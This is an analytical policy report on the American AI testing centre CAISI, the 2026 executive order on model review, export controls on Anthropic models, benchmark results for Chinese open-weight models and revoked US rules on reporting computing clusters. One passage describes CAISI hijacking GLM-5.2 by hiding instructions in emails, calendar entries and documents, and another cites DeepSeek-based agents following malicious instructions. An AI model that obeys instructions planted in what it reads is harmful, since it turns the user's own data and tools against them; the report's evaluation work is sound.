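The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page covers both testing and trade promotion. The centre evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and looks for backdoors in foreign systems. It also assesses how widely people use foreign AI and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the US economy and the adoption of American AI abroad among the centre's focus areas.

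In both documents, "competition" means competition between the United States and its rivals. Neither addresses whether America has too few frontier developers, or whether smaller ones can rent chips on fair terms. An office with the job of helping American AI win customers would probably find it awkward to raise those subjects.

### Money, staff and agreements

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at AI developers is legally required to listen to the centre. Bills in Congress would give it a firmer legal basis and more money, but it has neither yet.

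The centre's funding for 2026 is about $15 million. Of this, $10 million comes from Congress and the rest is half of a two-year loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. The British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. This suggests that the British institute finds more, but the American centre does some of its testing in classified settings and may report problems privately.

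The centre seems to have enough talent. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Its political protection is weaker. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him.

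The centre gets some extra capacity from outside partners. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, worked with it on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government chose the subject. Such partnerships let a testing body do more with a small budget, but they also make it depend on a company that sells services to the AI industry.

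The centre relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and later renegotiated their terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The agreements allow testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that testers can work in classified environments and study models with reduced safeguards or none. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website without giving a reason.

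All the developers in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use except Meta have therefore signed, and these four account for about 84% of the five developers' total. This broad coverage would make the centre a good place to collect figures on who uses how many chips, but the announced terms cover models rather than chips.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces in full. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for reviewing advanced models. They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary acting through the head of NIST. The order does not mention the centre, which was already testing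 such models.

The new system starts with classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". No compute threshold applies, so a developer can complete the process without disclosing how many chips it used.

A developer with a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day period is tied to this release, not to the public release, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves. That section of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

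Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. A May draft allowed up to 90 days for review, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The final version added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the three agencies must consult. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, opposed the order until the review period fell to 30 days.

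The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the agencies in charge can do the work. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but not much about AI. The order also does not settle what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree. The developer can formally go ahead, but it would have to consider what else the government might do to it.

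The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the tests or the start date. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret. Companies hoping to become trusted partners therefore had no published criteria.

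### The pause in publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The centre could still test models and share results within government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing.

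Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June to ask that the centre be allowed to publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argues that open findings help other researchers and let businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He doesn't object to the NSA's role and asks for the two bodies to work together.

CAISI has resumed publication, at least in part. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported instruction. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. In November the centre published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a harmful task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until February 2027.

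These publications cover testing methods and Chinese models. NIST's news list, which is incomplete, has no new report devoted to an American model. The assessments of Chinese models include some scores for American models as comparisons, but they don't describe what the centre found in an American model before its release or what the developer did about it.

The difference has a reasonable security justification. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so secrecy about its abilities protects nobody, while a detailed report on an unreleased American model could help attackers find its weaknesses. This argument is weaker once a model has been on sale for months, because withholding the report then mainly spares the developer embarrassment.

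### Controls on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The government's strongest intervention of 2026, the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, relied on export-control law rather than the executive order, so the order's assurance about licences offered no protection. Anthropic had first limited its Mythos model to selected organisations looking for security flaws, then released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public in June. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the directive on 12 June, and it covered every foreign national.

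According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it that foreign adversaries could get around the limits on finding software flaws. The classified tests did not exist yet. In February the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found that step unconstitutional. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute played any part in the June directive.

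The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on its abilities. Transformer found little sign that this affected the outcome, and describes the episode as a struggle among people close to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The centre was just as marginal when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

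CNBC reported in July, based on two unnamed sources, that officials were choosing the partners for Glasswing and Daybreak. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the partners themselves. The Next Web links the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle.

Export controls can work as a condition on a model's release, but the centre cannot impose them, because that power belongs to another part of the Commerce Department. Officials used that power before they had a settled test for when a model was too dangerous.

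### Who gains from going first

A model that finds software flaws is more valuable to those who get it early. A bank with early access can repair its systems before criminals get similar tools. A security company can build products around the model and sign up customers before its competitors have tried it. A large cloud company with early access might gain both advantages. These advantages follow from how the programmes work, but nobody has published figures on their size.

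The developers lose sales while they wait. Anthropic's revenue reached an annualised rate of $30 billion in early 2026, or about $2.5 billion every 30 days. Delaying one new model for that long would cost much less, since customers keep paying for the older ones. The same delay probably hurts OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google, because they still owe rent on their chips, while Google owns its chips and has advertising income. In a chip shortage, though, OpenAI and Anthropic could put the chips to other uses.

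The reported tip-off matters because a developer can gain from a rival's delay. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model ought to report it, but it may also profit if the government then takes the model off the market. Outsiders can't tell whether the warning was public-spirited, self-interested or both without knowing who gave it and what it contained.

| Claim about 2026 | What supports it |
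| --- | --- |
| Developers can offer up to 30 days' access and choose early partners with officials | The order's text in the Federal Register |
| Commerce told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals | Several reports, including the Brennan Center's, and Anthropic's withdrawal of the models |
| A warning from another company led to that directive | Reported, but the Brennan Center says only "apparently" |
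| Officials approve the Glasswing and Daybreak lists | CNBC's two unnamed sources, relayed by The Next Web |
| Early partners or rival developers gained sales | Inference from incentives |

The order has some advantages for small companies. A developer whose models fall below the hacking threshold has nothing to submit. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If officials did this on a large scale, early access would be less of a privilege for big companies. But a company they leave out can't use the order to challenge them in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

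Connections in Washington matter more when there are no public criteria. The Brennan Center warns that some developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation, and that they can appeal to him directly. It doesn't show that a donation bought any particular decision. Still, a start-up in Ohio or a hospital in Spain is unlikely to get the same hearing as a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

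Foreign customers lost all access to Fable 5 in June. Within days of the directive, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it costs as little as a quarter as much as comparable American models. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a model takes months to prepare, but customers who had just lost Fable 5 had a new reason to want weights that no government could stop them from using.

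None of this changed who owns the chips. A review can move customers from one developer to another for a few weeks or months, but the same cloud companies may well serve them before and after.

### Testing Chinese models

The centre has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, which are among the cheapest competitors that American developers face. Its work on DeepSeek goes back to September 2025. Nextgov/FCW reports that the centre found DeepSeek behind on accuracy, security and cost efficiency. The finding on cost efficiency seems to conflict with the low running costs that the British institute reported for DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the two comparisons may concern different models and tasks, and a cheap model that often fails can cost more per finished job.

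CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more detailed. The centre downloaded the weights and ran them on its own rented cloud servers with recent Nvidia chips, using the settings that Z.ai recommends. To check its set-up, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It didn't test Z.ai's own online service, so the results provide little evidence about what happens to data that customers send to China.

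The table gives the main results as percentages. Error margins run from about one to five points.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
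| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

On maths and science questions, the Chinese models match the American ones or come close. The gaps are much wider in hacking and on PortBench, a private test that the centre wrote. One explanation is that developers have tuned their models to well-known public tests, and the PortBench results do suggest that Z.ai's claim to be between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding is too generous. But outsiders can't check a private test, and PortBench might happen to suit American models.

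To compare models over time, the centre combines the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On its scale a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(lead ÷ 400)

If one model has an even chance of succeeding at a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. A 100-point lead multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

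By this method, GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The British study found the same four-month gap on its short hacking tasks, so the two findings support each other. But both institutes use the British testing software, so some of its faults could affect both findings.

The safety results for Z.ai were mixed. The centre tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents the model was working with. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. The model also resisted custom-made attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the American ones. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that lacked openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive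 biology questions more often than American models did.

In the later joint assessment, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of browser attack, running any code on the target, which the best American models achieved in about 20 of 41 cases. NIST calls these results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone.

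The centre tested American models with their outer layer of safeguards off, but ordinary customers get them with it on, so the results exaggerate the American lead from a buyer's point of view. The Decoder notes that the hacking skills in the Kimi K3 comparison are almost impossible to reach through public services. A company choosing a model to write code or answer customers should give those skills little weight.

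### The case for publishing

Security officials have good reasons to warn companies about some Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that cheap and widely used Chinese models create dependence even if Beijing does nothing. It wants governments to assess what the models can do as well as how far they trail American ones. The Washington Times (2026) quotes CAISI's finding that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 shows why such a figure shouldn't be applied to every Chinese model. Companies need published tests to learn which models are easy to hijack and make better choices.

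The chairmen of two House committees make a broader case in a report of 20 November 2026, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) worked on for seven months with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. A company that downloads a model can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and later users may never learn where the model came from. Someone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The report also describes break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

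The committees take part of their evidence from NIST, the centre's parent agency, which judged the newest model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) to be the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. In September an unnamed American developer went further and said the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its claim needs checking, but a five-month gap is within the British estimate of four to seven months.

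### Do the evaluations change what companies buy?

It is fair to ask whether published warnings could help American developers win customers back from cheap rivals. The centre has agreements with the American companies, includes the adoption of their products among its focus areas, and has recently published reports on their Chinese competitors but not on them. The Commerce Department, which runs the centre, also has Zhipu on its Entity List of companies subject to export restrictions.

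The centre's handling of the GLM-5.2 assessment counts in its favour. It used a special prompt from Z.ai for the maths tests, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower, and it reported the model's good hijacking results. A buyer could even read the report as an advertisement, because it describes a model about as good as GPT-5.2 that any company can download. DeepLearning.AI's price comparison suggests the model is also far cheaper than its American competitors.

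The centre's warnings don't seem to have deterred buyers so far. The House investigation obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. More than a year after the centre's first critical report on DeepSeek, it found that American companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. Adoption might have grown faster without the warnings.

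The House Homeland Security Committee names three companies and admits that much of the use is hard to track, so it gives a better idea of how common the practice is than of how large it is. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, reports that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, the largest such family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many variants probably have few users, so the count doesn't measure market share either.

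Official reports are likely to matter most to buyers who answer to the government. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluations when agencies acquire AI for a shared platform called USAi. A bank or a defence contractor might also avoid a model that NIST has criticised, even if only because its lawyers would ask about it. A start-up that runs the model on its own servers at a quarter of the price has less reason to avoid it.

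Chinese models may not stay cheap. The committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help Chinese developers bear heavy losses, and that new licences already require some large users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. If prices rise once companies depend on these models, the models will have provided only temporary competition. Companies can usually keep using weights they have already downloaded, which limits the damage, but models become outdated quickly.

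If the warnings did succeed, many buyers would have few alternatives. The House report finds that the United States has no open-weight model at the price and performance companies want, and its first recommendation is to build one. Until one exists, a company that gives up GLM-5.2 would probably buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three already use nearly three-quarters of the five leading developers' combined compute, and each extra customer gives them more revenue to spend on chips.

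## The revoked US rule on reporting large computing clusters

The United States nearly had a register of its largest AI clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make companies report these clusters and their largest training runs, and the department sent a first survey in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the department had finished a permanent rule. The safety institute never had a right to see the data.

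### What companies had to report

Executive Order 14110 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring developers to report any current or planned training run of more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) (Federal Register, 2023). Developers also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and what they had found in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

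The rule separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The duty applied whether or not the company trained models, so it covered cloud companies as well as developers.

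The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industries that support national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. But it never required companies to run any particular test.

### Who would have received the data

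The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office that later took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The bureau required companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, relevant models to complete its January 2024 survey. In September 2024, it proposed making the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024).

Under the proposal, a company would email a report to the bureau each quarter. The report due by 15 April, for example, would list the qualifying training runs and clusters the company planned up to 15 October. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

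The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split equally among 15, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This much paperwork is not a serious objection to the rule, since these companies spend billions on chips.

This part of the order required NIST, the safety institute's parent agency, only to write the guidance that companies would follow in red-teaming. The 2024 proposal does not mention the institute. The institute and the bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, and the bureau often runs industry surveys at the request of other agencies, so officials could probably have shared some of the results. But the institute could not demand the results and had no say in the questions.

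### How large the thresholds were

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster threshold works out at about 100,000 chips:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5 = 100,000

Real training runs get much less than the theoretical maximum out of their chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of this size takes about a month to reach the training threshold:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

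A smaller cluster of 20,000 H100s can complete the same run in about 145 days. The developer would have to report the run, even though nobody would have to report the cluster.

The calculation assumes 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, but neither the order nor the proposal specified a format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so a company that counted in 8-bit operations would reach the cluster threshold with only 50,000 chips.

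In September 2024 the bureau wrote that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. The threshold now looks low because the leading developers have grown so much since then. The table compares it with Epoch AI's median estimates of their fleets in December 2025, again at 40% utilisation.

| Developer | Fleet as a multiple of the cluster threshold | Time for the whole fleet to do 10^26 FLOP |
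| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 17 | 40 hours |
| Google DeepMind | 16 | 44 hours |
| Anthropic | 12 | 58 hours |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 10 | 70 hours |
| SpaceXAI | 6 | 113 hours |

No developer would put its whole fleet on one training run, and the chips are spread over many sites, so the multiples can't be used to count each company's reportable clusters. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents, can be compared with the threshold directly because its roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents are in one place. It has three times the threshold capacity and could finish a 10^26 run in under ten days.

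A register of clusters at this threshold would still have been short. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, they could have formed at most 160 clusters of 100,000. The register would have listed fewer, because many of those chips are in smaller groups or outside American control.

The order required the department to update the thresholds regularly. Raising them would have kept the number of reporting companies small and the reports focused on the most capable models. But it would have been a mistake for studying concentration, because smaller rivals would have stopped reporting first, and market shares can't be calculated from data on the leaders alone.

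### What the reports could have shown about concentration

With two years of quarterly reports, the bureau would have known who held the largest clusters, where they were and how quickly each company was adding to them. It would also have seen the companies' plans for the next six months. If a few buyers were taking most of the new capacity, the bureau's figures would have been far better evidence of it than Epoch AI's estimates.

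Some double counting was likely. The owner of Colossus 1 and its tenant, Anthropic, could both arguably "possess" the cluster. If both reported it, the bureau would have had to match their reports before calculating a total. The matched reports would also have been useful for showing which developers depended on which cluster owners.

The reports would not have included prices, contract terms or exclusive rights, which a competition authority most needs to see. Microsoft's exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud services, for instance, would not have appeared in a list of clusters. The follow-up topics in the 2024 proposal were training activities, model weights, red-teaming results and other matters of safety or national security.

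The bureau could perhaps have asked companies for more information. It notes in the Federal Register that most of its industry surveys include questions on financial performance, supply chains and competitive outlook. A question about cloud contracts might have fitted into a study of the defence industry, but the bureau gave no sign of planning to ask one. The Defense Production Act also bars officials from disclosing companies' answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so the Federal Trade Commission could not have obtained them from the bureau without such a decision.

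### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

A foreign company that cannot buy American chips may still be able to rent them. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed checks on such customers. American companies that rent out servers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's order could let it train a large model that might help in cyberattacks. The commerce secretary would be able to restrict or ban accounts for foreigners who had repeatedly misused American servers, or for customers in countries where such misuse was common.

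The interim test for these AI reports covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and ran on a cluster above the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold. A foreign customer renting 90,000 H100s could therefore have finished a 10^26 FLOP run in about 32 days without meeting the test, because the cluster would have been below the threshold.

In 2021, before anyone had proposed the AI reports, the department had asked for comments on identity checks. It received 21 comments. Some commenters expected criminals to get around the checks. Most worried about the cost to cloud companies, and others warned that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to non-American clouds. The department responded by letting each provider fit its checks to its size and risks, and by offering exemptions to providers with good precautions against abuse.

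That deals with part of the cost. A determined customer could still use a front company, although payment records and login addresses would give investigators leads. The checks would have helped little with concentration, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American and their rentals would not have appeared in the reports.

### The revocation and current law

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It is one of 78 executive actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation removed the order that the quarterly reporting proposal was meant to carry out. It did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports for as long as Congress keeps the act's powers in force.

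The identity checks had a second legal basis, an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. That order is not on the revocation list, but the department had not finalised the rule by March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still calling for compulsory screening in December 2026. Microsoft might gain from this, since a large cloud company can spread the cost of screening over far more customers than a small one can.

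No general federal duty to report clusters or training runs has replaced the order. Several bills deal with parts of the problem:

- The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau control remote use of restricted chips. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and it was still going through Congress in late July, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version covers a customer who rents bare machines, but not one who trains the same model on a managed cloud service.

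- The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department if they chose to (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)).

- A January 2026 draft bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would make identity checks on foreign customers compulsory by statute.

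All three are meant to keep American chips away from foreign adversaries, and none would produce a list of who holds the largest clusters. The broader FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee vote in August, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and that technology executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump instead.

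Export licences might have provided similar information. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era measure that the Trump administration rescinded, most countries faced limits on how many chips they could import. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that these limits could rise for providers that met security standards and accepted strict reporting. This would have given companies a reason to report. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)).

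Among the states, California has probably come closest. Its 2025 law SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold to decide which developers it covers. Those developers must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework, but the law does not require any of them to list their clusters. These requirements could be temporary. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a draft House bill from June 2026 would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and make large developers disclose catastrophic risks.

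### Disclosing compute by purpose

A government can know who has the chips without knowing how they are used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed in November that developers publish how they divide their compute, mainly so that outsiders can check whether a company has slowed its work on more capable models, as some proposals for pacing AI would require. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, includes rules on how developers must allocate compute.

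The method has four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip, who started the job, and the code or data involved.

2. It converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide whether each job contributes to more capable models. If a job improves both capability and safety, it counts as capability work. The company estimates idle compute separately.

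3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely errors and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability work.

4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example of a company that has not slowed down, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers and also feeds into training. These numbers are made up to show the format, so they are not evidence about any real developer.

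The random sample is a useful but small deterrent. If 5% of the compute a company labels as non-capability is mislabelled, a sample of 30 projects, drawn in proportion to compute, has about a 79% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.95^30). If only 1% is mislabelled, the chance falls to 26%. The auditor also has to recognise that the project is mislabelled, which may be harder than finding it.

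Dean and Larsen think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. They don't claim this for the basic method, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. If that means 6% of total compute, the error for OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 105,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a whole cluster at the revoked threshold.

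Two of the loopholes Dean and Larsen worry about most are research on outside computers that never enters the company's logs, and capability work labeled as safety work. Both can happen without anyone intending to lie, because staff who have to meet a target tend to classify doubtful projects in whichever way helps them meet it. Dean and Larsen want companies to rule out both practices explicitly, first in their SB 53 frameworks and later in financial disclosures or under a regulation with real penalties.

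These disclosures would be useful to a competition authority if they included absolute amounts. They could show that a developer had too few chips to serve its customers, or far more than its sales required. Percentages alone would not allow comparisons between developers, and the system would presumably exclude cloud companies that don't develop frontier models.

### How much compute goes to safety

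There are several figures for the share of compute that goes to safety research, but hardly any are measurements. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Its data-centre capacity grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a fifth of the earlier capacity is only about 2% of the later one. The pledge may also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the share somewhat higher.

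In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that 5% of a developer's compute goes to safety research, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. The split comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses it to ask who should give up compute if a regulator wants more safety research.

In Gan's model, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. Doubling the safety share to 10% by taking compute from capability research would therefore slow that research by only about 5% (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). Taking the same amount from customers would not slow the research, but customers would lose 11% of their compute.

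The better source of safety compute depends on what happens when the developer finishes its push for more capable models. If customers could then use the chips that research no longer needs, each month of delay harms them a lot, and taking the safety compute from them now does less harm. In the baseline, taking it from customers is the right choice if they end up with more than 63.5% of all compute. Below that, capability research should contribute as well. The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64% of the total, because a small cut then causes little delay.

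Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of this is capability research, capability research should pay. But the 73% could also include safety work and other internal uses, which the accounts don't separate. Disclosure by purpose would fill this gap. The figure also suggests that sales are a poor guide to how much compute a developer controls.

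The model's risk estimates warrant more caution. In one scenario, extra safety research that customers pay for cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but both the 75% and the rate at which compute produces safety knowledge are assumptions. Gan also acknowledges that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. A minimum safety share would give companies a reason to relabel capability projects as safety research, so the regulator would depend on an audit like the one Dean and Larsen propose.

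### Trade secrets, security and evasion

A rival that saw a developer's plans for new clusters could guess when the developer's next model was coming, or reserve power and chips in the same region first. Confidential reporting largely addresses this concern, and the Defense Production Act has protected other industries' responses for decades. But confidentiality also keeps the information from universities, journalists and smaller developers. A compromise would be to publish totals by region or type of owner after six months or a year, which would show the trend without revealing any one developer's plans.

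Dean and Larsen's proposal would reveal more to competitors, because the summary is public from the start. If a developer suddenly moved a fifth of its compute from customers to research, competitors could infer that it was working on something new. The detailed logs would stay inside the company. Some customers' contracts forbid the developer to keep their conversations, so the logs would omit them, which protects those customers but gives the auditor less to check.

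The security objection is harder to dismiss because a government file listing the largest clusters, their locations and the protections around model weights would be valuable to foreign spies. In its proposal, the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but also told companies to send their quarterly notices by email. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the most damaging information in the file would probably be how they are protected rather than where they are. A safer system would store locations separately from company names and leave the details of security measures at the company for inspectors to read there.

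Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in compute rules create loopholes that let developers undercount their compute. A developer might leave out failed runs, for example, or the compute it used to generate training data. The paper proposes accounting standards that reduce gaming without penalising companies for using compute for safety.

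The 2024 proposal dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in a single data centre, which would have stopped companies from avoiding reporting by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. But it also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted large clusters with slower connections. It covered American companies' foreign branches but did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so a company might have tried to avoid reporting by putting a new cluster in such a subsidiary's name.

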